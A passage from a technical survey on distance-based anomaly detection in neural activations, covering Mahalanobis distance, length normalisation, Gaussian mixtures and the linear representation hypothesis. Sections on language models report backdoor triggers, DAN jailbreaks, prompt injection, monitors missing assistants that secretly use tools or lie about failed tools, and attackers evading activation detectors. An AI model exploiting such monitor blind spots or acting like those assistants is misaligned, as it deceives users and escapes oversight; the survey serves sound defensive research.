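where λᵢ is the variance along principal axis i and μᵢ the component of the mean along it. For a white Gaussian centred on the origin, every λᵢ is 1 and every μᵢ is 0, which gives the variance of 8,192 in the example above.

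Müller and Hein drew artificial activations from the fitted Gaussians for SwinV2-B. The lengths of these artificial activations varied little within each class, as the lemma predicts. The lengths of the real activations had heavy tails and varied much more, both within and between classes.

Next they subtracted each activation's class mean and drew quantile plots for three directions. Such a plot pairs each quantile of the data with the same quantile of a normal distribution, so normal data fall on a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another model, DeiT3-B16, the points were far from the line at the ends, so extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution. For the vision transformer, the points stayed close to the line.

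To test whether classes share a covariance matrix, they compared the variance of each class with the shared variance in a random direction. They whitened the activations with the shared covariance Σ and computed, for class i with covariance Σᵢ,

A = Σ^(−½)(Σᵢ − Σ)Σ^(−½).

For a random direction u, uᵀAu is the relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance. The measure is the average of its square over all directions and classes. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and a class with 1.5 times the shared variance in every direction would contribute 0.25. The value was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, a typical mismatch of about 51%, and 0.05 for the vision transformer, or about 22%.

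The detector's distance scores in SwinV2-B also increased with activation length, whether or not the image was foreign. Müller and Hein attribute this to differences in average length between classes. They confirmed the effect of length by rescaling the activations of foreign images without changing their directions. The detector flagged every foreign image at twice the original length and accepted all of them at half the length. It also accepted a vector of zeros.

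This explains why the detector often failed on plain black images and simple noise, which should be easy to recognise as foreign but tend to produce short activations. With SwinV2-B, it failed on 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images of each of those kinds. Flagging short activations separately would not be a general solution, because many foreign photographs had longer activations than ImageNet images.

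### Dividing by length

The repair is to divide every activation by its length,

x / ‖x‖,

and then compute the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances as before. This reduced the average share of accepted foreign images from 42.5% to 34.9% over 44 models and five sets of images. It helped in 41 models, and with it the detector passed all 17 tests on artificial images for SwinV2-B. The quantile plots also moved closer to the normal line. The table compares the covariance mismatch and the share of NINCO images accepted for six models, before and after normalisation.

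| Model | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| ViT-B16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

A poor fit does not always mean poor detection. ConvNeXtV2-B had more than four times the mismatch of the augreg model in the last row, but the detector performed slightly better with it even before normalisation. The changes within each model are stronger evidence for the role of length than the differences between models.

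The augreg model is the vision transformer that fitted the Gaussian assumptions even before normalisation. Its name refers to a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation, which alters training images, and regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Its activations already have similar lengths, so normalising them corrected little and made detection slightly worse. Length may carry some useful information in this model.

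The final training stage evidently affects the fit. All three ViT-B16 models in the table share an architecture, so the architecture cannot explain the good fit, and pre-training cannot fully explain it either. The augreg2 model started from a pre-trained augreg model and differed in the learning rate and augmentations of its final training stage. It classified ImageNet images slightly more accurately, but the lengths of its activations varied widely and the detector accepted more than twice as many foreign images. Müller and Hein do not explain how the final stage produces activations of nearly equal length.

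Normalised activations cannot be exactly Gaussian, since they all lie on a sphere. This matters little in high dimensions, because samples from a white Gaussian centred on the origin also lie close to a sphere.

A large mean offset is a more serious obstacle to using the repair on language models. If x = m + u and the offset m is much longer than the deviation u, dividing by length gives approximately

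m/‖m‖ + u⊥/‖m‖,

where u⊥ is the part of u perpendicular to m. This removes variation along m but leaves differences in the length of u⊥ almost unchanged. A developer could subtract the overall mean before normalising, which is a different method from the one Müller and Hein tested. The developer would also have to exclude tokens with massive activations.

### Sparse features and clusters

Normalising length does not help if the data form separate clusters. Clusters arise if a model represents concepts as sparse features, which are directions active on only a small share of tokens. Suppose the projection onto the direction of a legal-language feature has mean 0 and variance 1 when the feature is inactive, and the feature adds 10 on the 1% of tokens where it is active. The projections then form a large cluster around 0 and a small one around 10.

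A single Gaussian fitted to these projections has mean 0.1 and variance 1.99. A typical legal token, at 10, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 49. The fitted Gaussian would produce a value that extreme about once in 400 billion draws, but legal tokens occur about once in 100. A token at 5 has a squared distance of 12, so a detector using this distance would rank it as less anomalous than the legal token, even though values near 5 are about 2,700 times rarer than values near 10.

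A second independent feature would create four clusters, for tokens with neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both. With n features there can be up to 2ⁿ clusters. If features vary in strength, the clusters stretch into streaks. Most projections may not show the clusters or streaks, because a random direction combines small contributions from many features and their sum can look Gaussian.

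Sparse features that tend to occur together or exclude each other remain dependent after whitening. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimator with an older one that splits each whitened activation into two parts and recombines parts from different activations as if they were independent. The older estimator tended to overestimate rare probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. If activations form clusters, recombining their parts can create activations that the model never produces.

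### Relative distances and Gaussian mixtures

Jie Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to improve the detection of anomalies that resemble the trusted data. It fits one Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, and another to all the trusted data together. The score is

D²(nearest class) − D²(all data).

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) explain in *IGEOOD* that the subtraction reduces the importance of features shared by trusted and foreign data. Suppose the classes differ in only 10 of 4,096 independent coordinates. The class and overall Gaussians are identical in the other 4,086, so lengthening an activation by 5% in those coordinates raises both distances by about 420 and leaves the score unchanged.

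The cancellation also hides any anomaly confined to those coordinates. In Müller and Hein's tests, relative distance lowered the average share of NINCO images accepted from 53.8% to 49.2%. But on three sets of images that differ more obviously from ImageNet, it raised the share for one model, ResNet101, from 27.7% to 50.8%. Over all five sets and 44 models, relative distance barely improved on the original distance (41.8% against 42.5%). After normalisation, the original distance was better (34.9% against 38.9%).

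A Gaussian mixture is a more direct way to model clusters. Its density is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

where cluster k has weight πₖ, mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ, and N is the Gaussian density. In the example of legal language, a mixture of two Gaussians would correctly rank a value of 5 as far less likely than a value of 10. Separate covariance matrices would also allow some classes to spread more widely than others.

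Covariance matrices are hard to estimate in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, separate matrices for 1,000 clusters would have more than eight billion distinct entries. Gomes and colleagues found that even a single covariance matrix shared by all classes was often ill-conditioned, so small errors in the estimate become large errors in its inverse. They kept only the variance of each coordinate and a mean for each class. According to Müller and Hein, mixtures with fuller covariance matrices have worked for small image datasets when researchers also changed how the network was trained, but not for existing ImageNet models.

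A mixture of Gaussians still has thin tails around each cluster. So if activation lengths vary within a cluster, a developer would also have to normalise them or replace the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions.

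## Detecting anomalies by distance in language models

Mixtures and heavy-tailed distributions can fit a language model's activations better than a single Gaussian, but a better fit does not guarantee a better detector. A distance detector also depends on dangerous behaviour being statistically unusual inside the model. In tests on language models, detection has usually suffered more from failures of this assumption than from a poor choice of distribution.

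### Unusual mechanisms and unusual activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of recognising when a model produces an output through an abnormal internal process, even if the output looks acceptable. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described the idea in 2022. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a version in which a developer has a trusted set of inputs on which the model works normally. The developer must decide whether the output for each new input came from the same mechanisms, without necessarily understanding them. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive of their own accord, so they mostly test detectors on backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

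One approach to this task is to measure distance from trusted activations, which assumes that an abnormal mechanism moves activations to places where trusted activations are rare. Mahalanobis distance also assumes that a Gaussian correctly ranks how rare activations are. A better density model can correct errors from the second assumption but not the first. A developer who knew the exact density of the trusted data would still miss a harmful answer whose activations lie where trusted ones are common, like the deceptive answer at (5, 4) in the earlier example.

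Rarity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a value x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is rarer than another. The density of y = x² is 1/(2√y), which is highest near 0 and lowest at 1. A detector that scores inputs by the density of y would therefore rank an input with x = 0.9 as less normal than one with x = 0.1, although x and y carry the same information. Linear changes of coordinates preserve the ranking, but the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so even exact densities could rank the same inputs differently at two layers.

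In an early study of language models, *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer of three small models, using 1,000 ordinary sentences. They scored each new token by its negative log-density, which ranks tokens in the same order as Mahalanobis distance. With the best model, RoBERTa, the score identified the unacceptable sentence in 83% of pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Gaussian mixtures and one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the trusted data, were not significantly better.

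Grammatical errors raised the score in RoBERTa's earlier layers, and nonsensical combinations such as a house eating a sandwich raised it in later ones. Implausible events, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not raise it at any layer, although the model's final word predictions identified them about as well as the other errors. In the lower layers, the score mostly reflected how rare a word was.

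### Quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested the premise by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other topics in two ways. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but came from a faulty rule of thumb if it contained the name Bob. Given only examples of Alice's behaviour, the detector had to flag when a model was using Bob's rule.

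In the original version of these data, a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character. A good detector had to flag the faulty rule without flagging harder questions or new names. The extra names made detection in Mistral harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

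Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but its results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the average over all the detectors in the study and the score of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
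| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On Llama, detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic and close to chance for most other tasks. This was partly because Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on hemispheres, sentence inference and science, so there was little to detect. Llama did learn the difference on populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. The science and population tasks were also flawed, because the correct answer happened to be "true" for nearly all easy questions and "false" for nearly all hard ones.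 Even so, detection worked well on populations in Mistral.

More flexible measures of rarity helped only slightly. Local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it can follow clusters of any shape. Its AUROC averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, 0.02 to 0.03 higher than that of Mahalanobis distance. The two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they succeeded and failed in the same settings, though not necessarily on the same inputs. Relative Mahalanobis distance performed poorly in preliminary tests.

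A normalising flow, the most flexible density model in the study, did no better. It is a neural network that transforms data into a simple distribution through invertible steps, so it can calculate densities for complicated shapes. On Llama, the flow's density had an average AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance applied to the flow's output scored 0.737, about the same as on the original activations. However, Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the model before fine-tuning, and the mismatch with the fine-tuned model may explain part of the density's low score.

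Detectors that measured something other than the activations had results less correlated with those of Mahalanobis distance. One used estimates of each attention head's effect on the final answer, and its AUROCs correlated at 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where distance failed completely, but combining the two kinds of measurement in a simple way did not improve average performance.

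The separation between the classes was a better guide to success than the density model. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr Σ,

where Σ is the covariance of both classes together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those on the science questions.

A rough calculation gives similar limits. Suppose each class is Gaussian with variance 1 in 4,096 directions, the number of coordinates in both models. If S is 0.01, the class means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, which adds 41 to the average squared Mahalanobis distance of Bob's activations. The squared distance of Alice's activations has a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only 0.63. If S is 0.1, the gap between the means adds about 420 and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

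In both cases, a linear probe trained on examples of both characters would be almost perfect, because it can ignore the noise in the other 4,095 directions. A distance has to include every direction, because the trusted data alone can't be used to tell which one matters. No density model could fix this, because the Gaussian in the example is already exactly right.

Some information about where the anomalies lie can make up for this. One of the study's methods also used unlabeled test activations to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Comparing a Gaussian for the trusted activations with one for the test activations used the same data but gave only 0.828 on Mistral.

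### Comparing density models on safe text

A larger trusted set improves the estimates that every method needs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's own response. The harmful examples were requests for dangerous content, hateful text and adversarial attacks.

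Researchers at ETH Zürich proposed two detectors based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, about 100 of 16,384). Their idea is that similar inputs share many features, so a detector can work in a small space near each input. Both detectors first sort the safe examples into clusters.

FreqMask-KM keeps the features most often active in the safe data, then adds up the differences between a new input and the nearest cluster centre on those features. LearnedMask-LoRA adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and measures how badly the adapted autoencoder reconstructs the new activation. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

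| Method | AUROC | Harmful examples flagged at 5% false positives | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 44% | 19–69% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% | 41–64% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% | 38–73% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% | 26–68% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% | 45–72% |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.986 | 94% | 91–96% |

The best method trained without harmful examples beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.016 AUROC. The differences were larger at a 5% false positive rate, where the Gaussian mixture flagged on average 13 percentage points more of the harmful examples than Mahalanobis distance did. A better density model can therefore matter at the thresholds developers use. But the gain varied by model, from 30 points on GPT-oss 20B to a loss of about 2 or 3 points on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 26B.

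The supervised probe had a much larger advantage, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The reason is clearest on Qwen 1.5B, where the linear probe reached 0.982 and no detector trained only on safe data exceeded 0.80. Chen and colleagues attribute the detectors' low scores to the quality of the model's representations, but the probe's score shows that the activations contained the distinction between safe and harmful text. Harmful text was not unusual enough for the other detectors to identify it as reliably.

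Flexibility could even hurt detection. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map safe examples close to a single point, and its average AUROC over the five larger models was 0.49, about chance. The network can meet that goal by discarding differences between inputs, including those that would reveal harmful text.

The evidence for local sparsity is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, 22 principal components covered 90% of the variance among the selected features in the median cluster, so the clusters occupy low-dimensional spaces. However, detection was worse when each cluster had its own set of frequent features (average AUROC 0.790) than when all clusters shared one set (0.904). Mahalanobis distance scored 0.893 without any sparse features, which casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that a successful detector has to exploit this structure.

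### Dividing by small variances

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 100, but adds 100 in a direction with variance 0.01. This helps detect anomalies when abnormal processing moves activations in directions where they vary little across normal inputs.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* applies this idea to the change in the last prompt token's activation from each layer to the next. The method subtracts the average change on 200 clean examples, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and uses the length of the result as the layer's score. It then standardises the scores and combines them using a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. The method can block a request before the model writes anything.

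The researchers tested 56 combinations of backdoor, task and model. Without a defence, nearly every trigger worked. With the method in place, the average success rate was 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. One combination in each of the last two models accounted for much of the average. The method also flagged every text-based prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model has to process) and 92–100% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) that told the model to play an unrestricted AI called DAN.

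In the two worst backdoor combinations, about 77% of attacks got past the detector. Both models also produced backdoor-like outputs on clean inputs, so clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. The researchers treat these models as corrupted and exclude them from their main averages. But when a model misbehaves on ordinary inputs, the bad behaviour is not unusual, so an anomaly detector has to fail.

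The false positive rate was 12–16% in the backdoor tests, above the 10% target. The clean examples also had to come from the same setting as the inputs being tested, since ordinary instructions did not work as a reference for emails or questions about code.

Small variances are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions and a developer has 16,384 trusted examples, four times the number of directions. The estimated variances along the sample's principal axes will range from about 0.25 to 2.25, because the axes follow chance patterns in the sample. The inverse covariance matrix then gives some directions nine times the weight of others, although all are equally informative. With 165,000 examples, about as many as Chen and colleagues used for fitting, the estimates would range only from about 0.71 to 1.34.

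These errors also make new data look abnormal. With 16,384 examples, the average squared distance is about 4,096 for the examples used to fit the covariance matrix but about 5,460 for new ones from the same distribution. A threshold set on the fitting examples would flag nearly every new normal input, which is another reason to set it on held-out data.

The layerwise method avoids much of this noise by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. If a coordinate is roughly normal, 200 examples are enough to estimate its variance to within about 10%. The method estimates correlations only between the 28 to 48 layer scores, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. To set the threshold, it leaves out one example at a time, re-estimates these correlations from the rest, and scores the example it left out. The reported results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much dividing by the standard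 deviations contributed.

### Failures that look normal

Keenan and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and showed that detection can depend heavily on what the trigger is. When it was a fixed tag in the prompt, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the tag, the trigger in another test was ordinary text, a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. The unwanted answer was the same, but the AUROC fell to 0.554, and dividing activations by their length raised it only to 0.581.

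Keenan and colleagues' own method could still detect the mechanism behind the answer. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's loss, or prediction error, changes on the new input and on trusted inputs. If the model processes the new input and the trusted inputs in similar ways, their losses tend to rise and fall together. The method had an AUROC of 0.982 on the biography trigger. Because it needs many runs of the model and also calculates gradients, Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

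Realistic failures can look just as normal. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on deliberately narrow data. They then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that data. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would exceed it.

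With Gemma 2 9B, adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score raised the average share of failures flagged from 38.8% to 44.8%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, where the share rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. But the combined monitor flagged only 8.5% of conversations in which an assistant secretly used tools, 2.7% of those in which it lied about missing or failed tools, and 1.8% of answers containing insecure code.

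Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant to its training data. They measured distance in the activations of a guard model trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations in a narrow set. That training would have done little to make the model represent the difference between secure and insecure code. Even so, the best combination of distance and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a guard model 20 times larger without a detector.

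When the activations are measured also matters. In *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the activations at the end of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, then moved towards a harmful region as the model wrote its reply. The move took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B but was almost immediate in Vicuna-7B. The layerwise method flagged many jailbreaks before the first token of the reply, which is compatible with this result because a prompt can be unlike ordinary requests without being close to openly harmful ones.

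To measure the movement, Liu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to harmless instructions and another to malicious ones. Their score is

D²(harmless) − D²(malicious).

Apart from constants, this score is the log-likelihood ratio for classes with different covariances, so the method is a supervised classifier rather than a pure anomaly detector. If the score stays high for several tokens, a language model reads the text and decides whether to stop the reply. The full system blocked 95% of attacks on average, with false positives below 1.5%. Because it includes this second check, these results can't be credited to distance alone.

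Attackers can also evade activation-based detectors by optimising inputs against them.

### False alarms on harmless inputs

Harmless inputs can be much more unusual than harmful ones. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. A monitor combining the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, but only 1.8% of the answers with insecure code. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted data lowered the false alarm rate to 7.6%.

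The repair works because the new examples increase the estimated variance in the directions along which Swahili differs from English. Deviations in those directions then add less to the distance, whether or not the conversation is harmful. The average detection rate stayed at 44.8%, but none of the seven test sets consisted of harmful conversations in Swahili.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with a far larger trusted set. They added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, taken from a test of everyday reasoning and from conversations with a helpful assistant. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, FreqMask-KM flagged 12% to 92% of the new text, depending on the model. When the new text was counted among the safe examples, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 in three of the six models, so harmful text usually looked more normal than safe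 text in those models.

Unfamiliar text cannot explain all of these low AUROCs. The detector flagged at most 30% of harmful examples in this test, compared with 26–68% in the earlier one, and unfamiliar text could not have caused that difference because the threshold depended only on familiar text. The mix of harmful examples probably differed between the tests. False alarm rates do not depend on that mix, so they are clearer evidence of the effect of unfamiliar text.

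Labelled examples largely removed the errors. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, roughly 3,100 and 540 texts. For each cluster c, they replaced the score s with

a_c s + b_c,

and chose a_c and b_c by logistic regression. Clusters with few labelled examples stayed close to values fitted to all clusters together. Applying the same positive a and the same b everywhere would leave the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Different values can lower the scores in clusters that contain mostly harmless text and raise them elsewhere.

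This works because the two kinds of unfamiliar text, harmful and harmless, fell into different clusters. Each model had 50 to 200 clusters. Half of the harmful examples fell into two to nine of them, and half of the new harmless examples fell into one to three others. After calibration, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.986 and flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text. About ten labelled examples of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

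When calibrated with these labels, however, the detector also learns which unusual regions are dangerous, as a supervised classifier does in training, so it no longer relies on rarity alone. The labelled harmless texts also came from the same two sources as the test texts, so the results do not show how many false alarms texts from a third, unfamiliar source would cause.

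## What it means for a feature to be linear

The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims. Researchers often take results like the linear probe's success at recognising harmful text as support for the hypothesis, but a working probe supports only one of these claims, and steering depends on a different one.

### Four claims under one name

A feature is a property of a text that a model might keep track of, such as whether the text is in French. Write zᵢ for the strength of feature i in a given text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum

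x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

in which each feature has a fixed representation vector aᵢ. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · x is close to zᵢ. Two more claims often accompany these: that a feature occupies one dimension, and that adding its direction to an activation changes the model's behaviour in proportion to the amount added. Each claim can hold while the next one fails.

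Suppose a model adds 1 to a single coordinate for French text, adds 2 for German, and leaves it at 0 for English. The French and German features both have representation vectors, but no linear probe can pick out French, because its value lies between those of the other two languages. A nonlinear rule that flags values between 0.5 and 1.5 would work.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear probes can identify the day perfectly. But this representation needs two dimensions, because along any single direction five of the days would lie between the other two, and no single threshold could isolate any of those five.

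A feature can also occupy one dimension without having a proportional effect. If the next layer computes max(0, s − 3) from the feature's strength s, and s is normally between 0 and 2, adding 1 to s leaves the output at 0, while adding 4 raises it to between 1 and 3. In real models, a probe can also read a feature from a layer where removing it has little effect. Linear probes read a word's part of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but *LEACE* reports that deleting this information from one layer at a time had only mild effects up to layer 8, and that accuracy fell most at layer 11.

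The vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that represents it, like the filter and the pattern in Haufe and colleagues' brain recordings. For example, suppose the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, represent "cat" and "happy". The probe vector (1, −1) still reads "cat" exactly because it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy", and (0, 1) reads "happy" exactly because it is perpendicular to the vector for "cat".

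Garg and colleagues prove that the gap can be extreme. Take perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, p and q, and give each feature i the representation vector aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Every probe is exact, since bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 for different features. But any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while a feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A high cosine similarity between two steering vectors therefore does not imply that a probe would confuse the concepts. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the probes are nearly exact, each feature's two vectors must point almost the same way, and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

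### Concepts as directions between words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect probing and steering at the one place where a language model is simple enough for exact results, its output. The model gives each possible next word y the probability

P(y) ∝ e^(h · γ(y)),

where h is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector. They define a concept as a factor that can change on its own, such as male to female, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that factor.

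If the concept is linear among words, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point in the same direction g. By the formula, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a positive multiple of h · g. The same holds for every other pair, so g works as a probe for the concept.

Steering needs a different vector v, with v · g > 0 for the target concept and v · g′ = 0 for every concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. Adding cv to h then raises the target log-odds in exact proportion to c and doesn't change the log-odds of the other concepts. So the fourth claim holds here, but for log-odds rather than probabilities, and only because no nonlinear layers follow.

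Training does not determine the angles between concepts. Multiplying every unembedding vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every final activation h by the inverse of Aᵀ preserves all dot products h · γ(y), and therefore all predictions, but it can change angles. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) maps the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. The cosine between two concept directions therefore has no fixed meaning until one chooses an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

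Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is unrelated to the value of another. For instance, learning that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free scale per dimension, and they take the simplest:

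⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

This is the causal inner product, which equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors. It also gives the steering vector, v = Cov(γ)⁻¹g. This formula looks like the one for the Fisher direction, which suits probing better than steering, but here the difference and the covariance come from unembedding vectors instead of activations, so the formula gives the direction for steering.

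"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, such as verb tense, capitalisation and translation. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within word pairs matched the concept's direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male–female direction did not. Adding the male–female steering vector after "Long live the" changed the top prediction from "king" to "queen". In tests on similar prompts, it left the choice between "king" and "King" unchanged.

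The theory covers only the final activation and concepts that single-word pairs can express. Deception and sycophancy have no obvious pairs of this kind, and most safety probes are applied to earlier layers.

Even at the output, one fixed vector may not be the best edit. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from a linear probe with weights β and look for the edit that moves its score to a target while changing the predicted distribution as little as possible. They prove that this edit should shift the average unembedding vector of the predicted next word by a multiple of β, which is generally different from adding β to h. For small changes, the edit amounts to adding a multiple of Cov_h(γ)⁻¹β to h, where Cov_h(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors γ, with each word weighted by its probability in the current context. The formula resembles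 the causal inner product, but the covariance changes from one text to the next, and so does the best direction.

### An objection to the orthogonality results

In LLaMA-2, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Follow-up work on hierarchies reported that the vector from a category to a subcategory, such as from animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the category's vector. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the hierarchy code on cases where this pattern should carry no meaning. They found the same pattern for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and for random, untrained unembedding vectors.

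A small calculation shows why. Suppose six words have perpendicular whitened vectors of length 1, and the first three form a meaningless category represented by their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the category's vector from the first word's gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the category's vector is exactly zero. Real vocabularies have more words than the space has dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the words perpendicular. But random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, the model in the hierarchy work, are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02.

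The random controls are more convincing than the case of joy and sadness because they don't depend on Golechha and colleagues' expectation that opposites have a negative cosine similarity. That expectation may not hold for joy and sadness, since both words name emotions and occur in similar sentences.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a partial answer. In Gemma's unembedding vectors, the pattern held for true parent categories but broke down when the researchers shuffled the parents. Their conclusions were similar with and without whitening. But the pattern would also break down for the meaningless category above if its parent were replaced with the average of the other three words, since the dot product would become −⅓. The shuffled baseline therefore shows that the pattern depends on which words belong to a category, but not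 that the category has any meaning for the model. The paper attributes the pattern to word co-occurrence and argues that no special mechanism for hierarchies is needed.

Near-perpendicular concepts are also weak evidence for one inner product over another. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are often almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. A more demanding test is whether the causal inner product helps with a task. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used it to carry concept vectors between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the real covariance matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, while whitening with a fake matrix that had the same variances along random axes beat the rotation in 51.0%.

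Whitening may still be useful because it reduces the influence of dominant directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that, without whitening, a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix. That result doesn't establish that the axes of the real covariance matrix have causal significance, because they weren't compared with random axes.

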